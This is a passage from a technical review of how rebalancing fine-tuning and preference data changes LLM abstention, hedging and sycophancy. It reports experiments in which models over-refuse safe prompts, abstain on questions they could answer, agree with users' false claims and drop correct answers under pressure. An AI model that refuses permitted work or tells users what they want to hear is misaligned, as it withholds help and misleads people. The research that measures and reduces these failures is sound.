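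As published, CRaFT's algorithm discards any open-ended question that the model got wrong in all ten samples, because correctness can't fall any further and $\Delta\mu$ therefore can't be negative. That would remove the clearest cases of ignorance. According to a caption in the same paper, CRaFT excludes only questions on which the model improved, which makes more sense.

Zhu and colleagues used one answered example for every four abstentions, from 5,000 MMLU questions or 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They didn't vary this ratio, so their results can't show whether 1:4 is a good choice. It is also unclear how they reached this ratio for Llama-3 on MMLU. With a correctness threshold of 0.5, only about 1,600 questions would remain after discarding those that improved, but a 1:4 split of 5,000 needs 4,000 abstentions.

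### What CRaFT gained and lost

Zhu and colleagues scored each model by its share of correct answers, $c$, and wrong answers, $w$, with the rest counting as abstentions. Their combined score has a geometric definition that simplifies to

$$\text{score}=c-\frac{c_0}{w_0}\,w,$$

where $c_0$ and $w_0$ are the original model's shares. If the original model gave two correct answers for every wrong one, each wrong answer cancels two correct ones. The original model always scores zero.

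The table shows correct/wrong percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the score in brackets. The researchers trained on MMLU and tested on held-out MMLU questions and ARC-c, a set of school science questions. They also trained on TriviaQA and tested on held-out TriviaQA questions and Natural Questions.

| Test set | No training | No training, but told to admit ignorance | Ordinary fine-tuning | Labels from correctness alone | CRaFT |
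|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8/33.1 (0) | 50.0/17.0 (15.6) | 69.5/30.5 (8.0) | 63.9/21.6 (20.4) | 53.3/9.6 (34.0) |
| ARC-c | 80.6/19.5 (0) | 65.3/14.4 (5.6) | 80.3/19.7 (−1.3) | 79.4/16.2 (12.2) | 74.1/12.7 (21.4) |
| TriviaQA | 66.8/33.2 (0) | 53.9/20.8 (12.0) | 55.0/38.1 (−21.8) | 45.4/13.2 (18.8) | 43.5/10.9 (21.5) |
| Natural Questions | 40.3/59.7 (0) | 31.1/38.6 (5.0) | 21.0/48.5 (−11.7) | 17.2/25.6 (−0.1) | 19.0/27.5 (0.4) |

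CRaFT scores best on three of the four test sets, but it does so by abstaining more. On MMLU, it abstained on 37.1% of questions, compared with 14.5% when labels were based on correctness alone. Wrong answers fell by 12.0 percentage points and correct answers by 10.6, so almost half of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. Across Llama-2 and Llama-3, the share of correct answers fell in seven of eight such comparisons. CRaFT is good at reducing errors, but these results don't support the claim that it reduces over-abstention.

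Telling the untrained model to admit ignorance worked better than CRaFT on Natural Questions. Prompts can also cause over-abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4-nano answered 61.9% of a set of answerable logic problems correctly, but abstained on 69.4% of them once the prompt offered an "Unknown" option. Developers should therefore measure abstention with the prompts the model will receive in use.

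### Choosing abstentions by their gradients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, also start by sorting questions by correctness, but choose the abstention examples by their effect on training. Let $g(x)$ be the loss gradient when the target for question $x$ is "I don't know". Let $\bar g_U$ be the average of these gradients over unknown questions and $\bar g_K$ the average over known ones. GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest value of

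$$g(x)\cdot\bar g_U.$$

A high value means that training on $x$ should also make the model more likely to abstain on other unknown questions. GRAIT then weights the loss of each selected example in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot(\bar g_U-\bar g_K)}{\tau}\right).$$

This favours examples that promote abstention on unknown questions much more than on known ones. With $\tau$ set to 0.05, a difference of 0.05 in the fraction's numerator changes the weight by a factor of about 2.7. The weights average 1, so the total weight of the abstentions doesn't change and the ratio stays at 1:4. For the answered examples, GRAIT selects the questions with the highest correctness.

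The researchers used the same datasets and models as the CRaFT paper, and compared GRAIT with R-Tuning, CRaFT, ordinary fine-tuning and the untrained model with each prompt. The results for the three abstention methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| Test set | R-Tuning | CRaFT | GRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.9/21.6 (20.4) | 53.3/9.6 (34.0) | 50.4/6.9 (36.4) |
| ARC-c | 79.4/16.2 (12.2) | 74.1/12.7 (21.4) | 70.2/8.7 (34.3) |
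| TriviaQA | 56.6/28.3 (−0.5) | 57.8/27.7 (2.0) | 55.3/18.3 (18.5) |
| Natural Questions | 25.1/74.9 (−25.6) | 27.0/57.6 (−12.0) | 21.9/38.8 (−4.4) |

GRAIT scored best on every test set, again with fewer correct answers than CRaFT. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, it scored 20.1 on MMLU and 22.0 on TriviaQA, compared with 12.5 and 14.8 for CRaFT. On Natural Questions, Llama-3 scored worse with each of the three methods than with no training.

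CRaFT's TriviaQA score for Llama-3 is 2.0 in the GRAIT experiments but 21.5 in the CRaFT paper. The GRAIT experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, while the CRaFT paper trained the whole model for that task. The training method seems to have mattered more than the choice between CRaFT and GRAIT.

Most of GRAIT's benefit came from selecting the examples. Removing the weights lowered its scores by at most 1.4 points, while removing the gradient-based selection lowered its MMLU score on Llama-3 from 36.4 to 20.9.

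The choice of answered examples mattered just as much. Using the questions with the highest correctness gave an abstention rate of 42.7% on MMLU, compared with 18.1% for a random choice of known questions and 10.7% for the known questions with the lowest correctness. The prescribed ratio was 1:4 each time, yet the abstention rate varied by a factor of four. The researchers suggest that the answers the model was less sure of resembled the abstention examples, which made it harder for the model to learn when to abstain.

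They also found a correlation of 0.886 between an abstention example's influence on known questions and its influence on unknown ones, so examples that strongly teach abstention tend to affect both. They conclude that they can reduce over-abstention but not eliminate it. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) tries to improve the labels by building the training data from the model's internal beliefs.

### Rewriting against reweighting

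Recent evidence favours rewriting responses over changing their weights. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated which fine-tuning examples most influenced abstention in four models. They then either deleted 2.5% of the data, doubled its weight or rewrote it, and trained again.

Rewriting the responses as abstentions consistently made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as answers made the models abstain less. Deletion and upweighting had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and changing the strength of the weights didn't help. But the selected examples were not all abstentions, so the experiment didn't test upweighting the whole category. The main measure also covered only unanswerable questions, so it couldn't show over-abstention.

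### Models that retrieve documents

A model that retrieves documents may be able to answer a question it otherwise couldn't, or it may retrieve nothing useful, so the strata depend on both the model's knowledge and the documents. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*

When the prompt contained ten irrelevant passages, the untrained model abstained on 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory. R-Tuning raised this to 67.8%. Without any passages, the rates were 0% for the untrained model and 10.5% after R-Tuning.

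Zhou and colleagues then added irrelevant passages to the training prompts and chose whether the target response was an answer or an abstention based on what the model already knew. This lowered over-abstention with irrelevant passages to 27.0%. However, the training prompts never included a useful passage. When one of the ten passages was useful, the new model abstained on 23.0% of all questions, while the untrained model answered all of them.

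Training on both kinds of prompt fixed that fault, but the model then rarely abstained. When given only irrelevant passages, it declined 8.6% of the questions it should have declined. The added examples with useful passages all had answers as their responses, which may have shifted the balance too far toward answering.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine retrieved documents with their own knowledge, shows a similar trade-off. Training with Trust-Align raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% for a 3B model and from 57.0% to 89.7% for a 7B model. But the trained models attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration in the comparison attempted at least 73.1%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that abstention training moves models along the trade-off without improving it.

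### The order of knowledge and safety training

Many developers want a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge and to refuse harmful requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three models to do both, using CRaFT for knowledge and the FalseReject dataset for safety. They tried the two stages in each order, and also a single run on the mixed data. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K and the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts, all in percent.

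| Model | Before | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9/65.5/26.4 | 61.8/66.6/15.2 | 46.6/35.3/74.8 | 55.4/52.3/16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0/62.6/35.3 | 70.5/70.1/18.2 | 61.5/60.2/65.8 | 64.3/61.6/22.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.2/47.6/82.8 | 69.6/51.8/32.4 | 60.3/45.3/84.2 | 62.5/46.3/35.8 |

Training on knowledge first and safety second preserved general ability best in all three models. The opposite order lowered general ability and left the models refusing most of the safe prompts. Both orders used the same data sources, so a developer who checked only the combined ratio would have expected similar results.

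The safety data may explain much of this. FalseReject is designed to reduce unnecessary refusals as well as teach necessary ones, so training on it last could correct some of the caution from the knowledge stage. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's refusal of safe prompts from 26.4% to 59.6%, though it was meant to make the model admit ignorance. The best order could be different with another safety dataset.

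Son and colleagues also found that the two behaviours overlap inside the models. For each behaviour, they measured the average difference in internal activity between prompts the model should decline and matched prompts it should answer. At the layer where the directions of these two differences were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. This makes it plausible that training one behaviour would affect the other.

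Later training can also undo gains in abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested the Tülu models across their training stages and found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards made abstention worse. Fine-tuning for reasoning also made models worse at abstaining, although it improved their accuracy. Developers therefore need to measure abstention after the final training stage.

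### Hedges inside answers

Of these methods, the main version of R-Tuning comes closest to controlling hedges, but its hedge is a fixed sentence that the model completes when asked whether it is sure. The completed sentence doesn't show how often the model would write "probably" in an ordinary answer.

A search of papers from 2025 onward found no experiment that varied the share of hedged answers in training data and measured how often the trained model hedged. In related work, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) counts hedges in model output and finds that models mostly use about one per sentence, whether or not they are told to use at most one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite an answer with hedging words that match a given level of confidence. A developer could use that method to regenerate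 training responses, but would still have to measure how often a model trained on them hedges.

The abstention results are a poor guide to the hedging rate. A typical abstention replaces the whole answer, so one decision near the start determines whether the answer counts as an abstention. Hedges can appear anywhere in an answer, and more than once. If each sentence has an independent 10% chance of containing a hedge, about 65% of ten-sentence answers will contain at least one. A target of "10% hedged" could therefore mean very different things for sentences and for whole answers.

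Hedges also vary in strength. "Possibly" and "almost certainly" both express uncertainty, so a model could hedge at the target rate and still sound far too confident or far too doubtful. The CRaFT and GRAIT papers count a hedged correct answer as correct, so their scores wouldn't show this problem.

Kang and colleagues' argument may also apply to hedging, since it depends on the loss and holds for any pattern in the responses. If so, a model trained on hedged answers to unfamiliar questions will tend to hedge on new unfamiliar questions. A developer could test this by hedging 10%, 30% or 50% of the training answers to questions the model doesn't know, leaving the other answers plain, and counting the trained model's hedges separately for known and unknown questions.

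## How is agreement with the user rebalanced without teaching contrariness?

Sycophancy is agreement that follows the user's view instead of the evidence. To reduce it, a developer has to make the model agree less with false claims without reducing its agreement with true ones.

Suppose 1,000 training examples each contain a claim by the user, who is right in 600 cases and wrong in 400. The responses agree with 590 of the true claims and 210 of the false ones, so the data agree with the user 80% of the time. The developer sets targets of 98% for true claims and 5% for false ones, which leaves a little room for claims that are hard to judge. The overall agreement rate is then

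$$0.6\times 98\%+0.4\times 5\%=60.8\%.$$

The developer could not have chosen 60.8% directly, because the overall agreement rate depends on how often users are right. If they were right in 800 cases, the same two targets would give 79.4%. An overall rate of about 80%, nearly ideal for that dataset, would be far too high for this one.

A dataset can also be bad even when its overall rate of agreement is right. The table shows what happens if the developer deletes agreeing examples at random.

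| Dataset | Agreement with true claims | Agreement with false claims | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 52.5% | 80.0% |
| Separate targets | 98.0% | 5.0% | 60.8% |
| Random deletion until the overall rate is 60.8% | 95.8% | 30.0% | 60.8% |
| Random deletion until agreement with false claims is 5% | 73.7% | 5.0% | 16.0% |

In the last row, more than a quarter of the responses to true claims disagree with the user, so training on them would teach the model to be contrary. As with refusals, random deletion lowers the odds of agreement by the same factor for true and false claims. Regeneration avoids this because the developer rewrites 190 of the 210 agreements with false claims as corrections and leaves the responses to true claims unchanged, since they are already at their target.

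### Making truth independent of the user's opinion

Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a dataset with this structure in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023). They first measured sycophancy in the Flan-PaLM models, which range from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. All but the smallest model almost always disagreed with obviously false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

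The researchers made training examples by turning labelled texts from 17 public datasets into claims. For example, the film review "this movie is great", labelled positive, could become the true claim that its sentiment is positive or the false claim that it is not. They then added a user who was randomly assigned to agree or disagree with the claim. The correct response depended only on whether the claim was true.

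If both random choices are 50/50, the user is right in half of the examples. The training responses agree with the user in exactly those examples, so the overall agreement rate is 50%. Training on this data therefore favors neither agreement nor disagreement as a general habit.

The method also needs claims that the model can judge. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct responses will seem to side with the user at random, and it may learn to answer randomly. Wei and colleagues therefore showed each model 100,000 examples with the user's opinion removed and dropped those it got wrong, so the right training set depended on the model, as with abstention.

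This filter mattered for the larger models tested. The 62-billion-parameter model was close to perfect on the false sums after full filtering, but behaved erratically without it. The smallest model still agreed with every false sum, with or without filtering. A model that guesses between two options is right about half the time, so the filter probably kept many claims that this model could not judge.

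The researchers mixed five parts synthetic data with one part ordinary instruction data and trained the models for 1,000 steps. The larger models then rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user thought. On questions with no correct answer, the models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

Wei and colleagues also varied the ratio of synthetic data to ordinary instruction data. On the false sums, 16% synthetic data was enough to change the larger models considerably, and higher shares made little further difference unless the instruction data was removed entirely. On the opinion questions, more synthetic data almost always reduced sycophancy, with the largest reductions above 66%. They did not vary the balance of agreement and disagreement within the synthetic data.

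The results don't rule out contrariness. Every sum in the test was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge not checking whether the models could still agree with correct sums. They tried this in preliminary work, but the models, especially small ones, could not reliably recognise correct sums even when no user gave an opinion. The balanced training data make blanket disagreement less likely, but only a test on true claims could rule it out.

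### Overcorrection

Later experiments give some reason to worry that the synthetic-data method may work less well on topics unlike its training prompts. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma-2-2B as a baseline for their own technique. On survey questions about language research, the share of answers that matched the user's view fell from 91% to 49%, roughly chance level. It fell only from 90% to 80% on philosophy questions and barely changed on political ones, where it was already near 50%. The training prompts closely resembled the language-research questions, which probably explains much of the difference.

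Another benchmark in the same experiment measures whether a model favours the user's ideas over someone else's. A positive score means it favours the user, and training moved the score from 0.53 to −0.74. On a test of disputes between the user and a friend, the score went from −0.28 to −1.82, further towards the friend. But the model became more accepting of delusional statements, a score that rose from 2.90 to 3.52. Training seems to have biased this small model against the user in some situations without making the model better at spotting false claims.

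*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested overcorrection more directly, on 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly. A simulated user offered the correct answer but said they were unsure. Models given supervised fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's reinforcement-learning method accepted 64.8% to 79.6% and also resisted sycophancy well.

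A model may be right not to accept a hesitant suggestion that comes without evidence. In this test the user was always right, but the model couldn't know that. The comparison between the two methods is more informative than the low acceptance rate alone because it shows that a model can resist false suggestions without rejecting most of the true ones.

### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

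Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, avoid this ambiguity by giving the model a reason to change its answer in only one of two conditions. The model first answers a question alone. If its answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one in the second turn and asks whether the model is sure. If its answer is wrong, the model instead receives a reference note that supports the right one.

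The model should have a low yielding rate (the share of initially correct answers it abandons under pressure) and a high updating rate (the share of initially wrong answers it corrects after reading the note). Ma and colleagues also measured updating when the user presented the note's content as their own belief.

They used four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects), EX-FEVER (claims to verify) and AQuA (mathematical reasoning). These are the average rates before any further training:

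| Model | Yielding | Updating on a note | Updating on the same content from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models too readily followed a user who merely insisted, yet they updated less often when evidence came from the user than when the same evidence came in a note.

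Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. One training set taught the model to keep correct answers under pressure, another taught it to update on evidence, and a joint set combined the two. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell lists the percentage-point changes in yielding, updating on a note, and updating on the user's evidence, in that order.

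| Training data | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −26.6 / +0.1 / −3.0 | −41.9 / +9.6 / +11.3 | −32.9 / −53.7 / −48.9 | −25.9 / −18.3 / −53.2 |
| Update on evidence | +20.7 / +7.8 / +7.7 | −26.4 / +11.5 / +18.8 | +4.2 / −12.5 / +9.1 | +11.7 / +15.0 / −3.0 |
| Both | −20.8 / +11.9 / +11.9 | −46.9 / +13.5 / +20.1 | −26.4 / +0.9 / +9.7 | +11.1 / +7.3 / −0.2 |

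On EX-FEVER, training the model only to resist pressure made it yield less often, but the rate at which it correctly updated its answers also fell by about 50 points. Adding examples of correct updating eliminated that drop and kept most of the reduction in yielding. These examples work much like contrast examples for refusals, because they cover the cases where the model should change its answer.

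Joint training was less successful elsewhere. With DPO, one measure improved while another got worse in 7 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. The same happened in 6 of the 16 with supervised fine-tuning on the better response from each pair. Qwen3-8B was the hardest to improve with DPO, possibly because it rarely yielded before training. Even training it only to resist pressure made it yield more on every dataset.

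The count of 7 makes the trade-off look somewhat worse than it was, because it includes any decline, however small. For example, Gemma's only joint trade-off was on EX-FEVER, where yielding fell by 15.4 points, updating on the user's evidence rose by 4.9 and updating on a note fell by 0.5. The TruthfulQA test has only 120 questions, so a few changed answers can move a rate by several points.

The experiment provides more evidence about the content of the data than about its ratio. Ma and colleagues built the pairs from each model's own behaviour, which gave Llama-3.1 336 pairs about pressure and 875 about evidence, and Qwen3 1,006 about pressure and 786 about evidence. They didn't vary these proportions. The joint set was also larger than either of its parts, so its advantage could come partly from extra training.

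The notes also always supported the correct answer, so a model could get a perfect score by following every note and ignoring every bare assertion. That model would be easy to mislead with a false document. A developer who used this design for training would need to add examples in which the evidence is wrong or irrelevant and the model keeps its answer.

### Why the two behaviours move together

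Ma and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models by identifying, for each behaviour, the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's preference between the right and wrong answers. Between 38% and 90% of the top 50 neurons were the same for yielding and updating, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. Copying the activity of the most important components from a run with feedback into one without it reproduced much of the shift towards a new answer, so these components do seem to contribute to the shift.

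The researchers also measured how each kind of feedback changed the model's internal activity. The average directions of the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84. Some of this similarity may simply reflect the shared baseline, a conversation with no second turn, because any effect of adding a second message, whatever its content, would appear in both directions.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing the user with other sources. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For half of the questions, the suggestion corrected the model's original wrong answer, and for the rest it was wrong.

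Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of that source's correct suggestions, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. A low adoption rate, like an overall agreement rate, can hide a failure to accept good corrections.

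The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts that mentioned only the user. For the open-weight models, they also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it answers. These methods lowered adoption of the source's suggestions as well as the user's, and the two drops were correlated at 0.87 among frontier models and 0.90 among open-weight ones. None of the methods changed the training data, so the correlations are only indirect evidence about rebalancing, but they are still a reason for developers to measure both kinds of adoption after any attempt to reduce sycophancy.

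One possible explanation is that the models treat any assertion in the prompt as evidence and give the user's assertions too much weight. In line with this, a user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount whether the prompt said the user would see the reply or only a private grader would. When the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

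Shapira and colleagues also removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy from each of two open-weight models. The models then yielded less to users, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights matched the original set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new samples. This suggests that sycophancy and accepting valid corrections depend on some of the same weights, but far from all of them.

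Better instructions can reduce sycophancy to some extent without making a model contrary. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested a prompt that has the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. It brought sycophancy close to zero in six models without making them less responsive to real evidence. A plain instruction to avoid sycophancy worked less well and sometimes backfired. These results are about prompting, though a developer could try using such a prompt to write replacement responses for training.

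### How preference data comes to reward agreement

Fixing the supervised examples may not be enough if later training rewards agreement again. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Some possible responses agree with it and others correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can directly teach the reward model which kind to favour. Let $P$ be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in such a pair. For the standard type of reward model, the bias is the average log-odds,

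$$B=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

If the reward model fits the preferences exactly, it gives agreement a higher average reward whenever $B$ is positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is ridiculous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09, so correction gets a slightly higher average reward.

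Reinforcement learning then enlarges the difference. In the simplest case, every agreeing response gets the same reward and every correcting response gets a reward lower by $\Delta$. The odds of agreement after training are

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\beta\Delta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues reward over staying close to the original model. With $\beta=5$ and a gap of 0.4, a model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time would end up agreeing about 65% of the time.

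To see how common such gaps are, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each test prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

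Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user's false belief. In the simple case above, the smallest penalty that keeps this agreement from increasing equals the gap, 0.4. Agreement with the false claim would then stay at 20%, so the penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there. The same penalty would discourage correct agreement if it were applied to prompts where the user is right. They derive this correction mathematically and leave its practical benefits for future work.

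### Why each claim needs a validity label

Both the penalty and any rebalancing of the preference data require someone to decide which users are wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make that judgment in three public preference datasets. The model labelled each user claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It also scored how agreeable each response was, from a strong challenge to explicit validation.

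The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

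HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena look similar in the first row but differ greatly in the last. Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is appropriate because the claims are true. In Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreement even more strongly for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. In Community Alignment, raters slightly favoured correction where it was needed. Some of these differences may be due to who the raters were and what instructions they received.

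If the data is labeled for whether the user's claim is valid, a developer can change the weights only where raters rewarded agreement with something false. In HH-RLHF as a whole, raters chose the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Giving the second group a weight of 1.43 would balance the two, but it would also weaken the reward for agreeing with valid claims, which could teach a model to be contrary.

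The labels need categories besides true and false. A user's account of their own pain can't be verified, and a model shouldn't fact-check a religious belief, so neither belongs in a stratum with a 5% agreement target. Label errors matter here, as they do for refusals. If a labeller mislabelled 8% of the 600 true and 400 false claims, responses that followed the labels perfectly would miss the targets in both strata.

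Preference data can also be biased when a language model chooses the preferred responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rules rewarded validating the user's views or avoiding corrections. For each of 20 values, they trained one small Llama model with rules that emphasised the value and another with rules that favoured its opposite. The models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to show this effect, and randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

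Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data by whether the claim is valid, its topic and how open the user is to disagreement, then reweighting the groups where agreement is inappropriate. They did not train a model on the reweighted data. *Chunky Post-Training* came closer to directly testing how the data's balance affects contrariness, by varying the number of rejected false statements and counting rejections of true ones. However, that experiment concerned statements in general, not pressure from a user.

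## What else changes in the data when a ratio is changed?

Changing the proportion of refusals, hedged answers and agreement in a dataset usually also changes the mix of prompts and the wording of the responses. These side effects can alter the trained model's behaviour even when every stratum reaches its target ratio. The data can become less varied, and a surface feature such as length or an opening phrase can become a cue for which behaviour to choose.

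### How each operation loses variety

Downsampling removes prompts along with their responses. Cutting refusals to 5% of the medical stratum meant deleting 263 of its 300 refusals at random. If five of the 300 concerned anaesthetics, there is a 52% chance that all five were deleted. If 20 did, the chance of losing all of them is about 7%. Rare topics are therefore the most likely to be lost from the data, unless the 700 answers also cover them.

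The deleted prompts are probably not typical medical questions either. Whoever wrote the refusals presumably found the questions alarming, so many of them are harmless prompts that sound risky, the kind needed for contrast examples. Regenerating the responses would keep these prompts and pair them with answers. Xue and colleagues found that 248 closely matched benign prompts reduced over-refusal more than about 22,000 ordinary ones, so deleting such prompts could remove especially useful data, though their experiment didn't test deletion.

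Balancing can also remove a lot of data. In *DT-Guard*, it removed about 28% of the examples. That doesn't mean the trained guard model was any worse.

Upweighting keeps every prompt but can make training depend heavily on a few of them. In the reversed medical stratum, for example, 50 refusals accounted for 30% of the training weight.

When developers regenerate responses, they often discard the prompts for which no one can produce an acceptable new response, so the prompts that remain are the ones whose responses were easiest to rewrite.

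### The prompts that regeneration drops

López-Ávila and colleagues counted these failures when they generated refusals to requests for political manipulation. They instructed the model to refuse each harmful prompt, then used a classifier called WildGuard to check whether the response was a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.88%) had no accepted refusal.

They then built another version in which they retried each failed prompt once with the same instruction, then made further attempts with a stronger one. Only 79 prompts (0.20%) still had no accepted refusal.

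López-Ávila and colleagues argue that the dropped prompts may be the hardest cases. This is plausible, since the model failed to refuse them even when told to, but the researchers did not measure difficulty, and the counts don't show whether these prompts were harder. If every prompt had the same 19.88% chance of failing at each of four attempts, about 0.16% would fail all four, close to the observed 0.20%. But the stronger instruction should have made the later attempts more successful, so some prompts could still be much harder than others. The researchers did not log how many prompts each stage recovered.

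They also tried Graft, a repair that takes less work and gives each failed prompt a general-purpose refusal taken from another prompt. This restores the lost prompts but repeats the same refusals, so the prompts become more varied but the responses less so.

It is unclear which repair trains a better model. After 12 epochs with the same added benign data, Qwen3-8B refused 84.2% of political manipulation requests with the retried data and 79.5% with Graft. The DeepSeek model refused 54.4% with the retried data and 79.2% with Graft. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that either method is better overall.

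Filters can also remove some kinds of prompt more than others. The same researchers generated 12,175 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and used WildGuard to check both the prompts and the model's answers. The checks removed 1.3% of the prompts that relied on words with two meanings, 3.7% of those with political metaphors and 6.3% of those with satirical or journalistic language. Some of the removed prompts may have been harmful. Losses this small are unlikely to matter much, but a stricter filter could have the same bias on a larger scale.

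Variety in prompt length may also matter. López-Ávila and colleagues trained one model on harmful prompts with controlled lengths and another on prompts generated without length control. The first model refused more requests for political manipulation at every prompt length, with the largest gap for prompts of two to eight words. However, the second set also contained deliberately borderline requests, so length may not explain the whole difference.

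### Choosing which examples to keep

A developer who has to delete examples can choose them deliberately. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested several ways to choose safety examples. They added 50 to 1,000 of them to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the combined data.

They first sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. In trials with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests gave the strongest protection. They then compared choosing examples at random with choosing equally from each harm topic, both from all the safety examples and from only the refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, with confidence intervals.

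| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced by topic | Balanced by topic, only refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 ± 2.5 | 49.5 ± 1.8 | 46.9 ± 1.6 |
| 150 | 27.4 ± 3.7 | 23.4 ± 1.1 | 20.4 ± 3.0 |
| 250 | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 13.3 ± 1.9 | 11.9 ± 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 ± 0.9 | 6.4 ± 0.6 | 6.3 ± 0.7 |

Balancing by topic alone lowered the attack rate by 4 points with 150 examples and by less than 2 points at the other sizes in the table. The intervals overlap, so the benefit of topic variety is fairly uncertain. Selecting refusals of harmful requests helped a little more. The number of examples had a much larger effect than either. Cutting a random selection from 1,000 examples to 150 raised the attack rate by about 20 points, and better selection lowered it by only 7.

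Pham and colleagues also tried choosing the examples closest to the centre of each topic, which reduces variety within the topic. At every size from 250 examples up, this did worse than random selection did on average. With 1,000 examples, 8.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 7.1% for random selection. The central selection had only one run per size, so this is weak evidence that typical examples work less well than varied ones.

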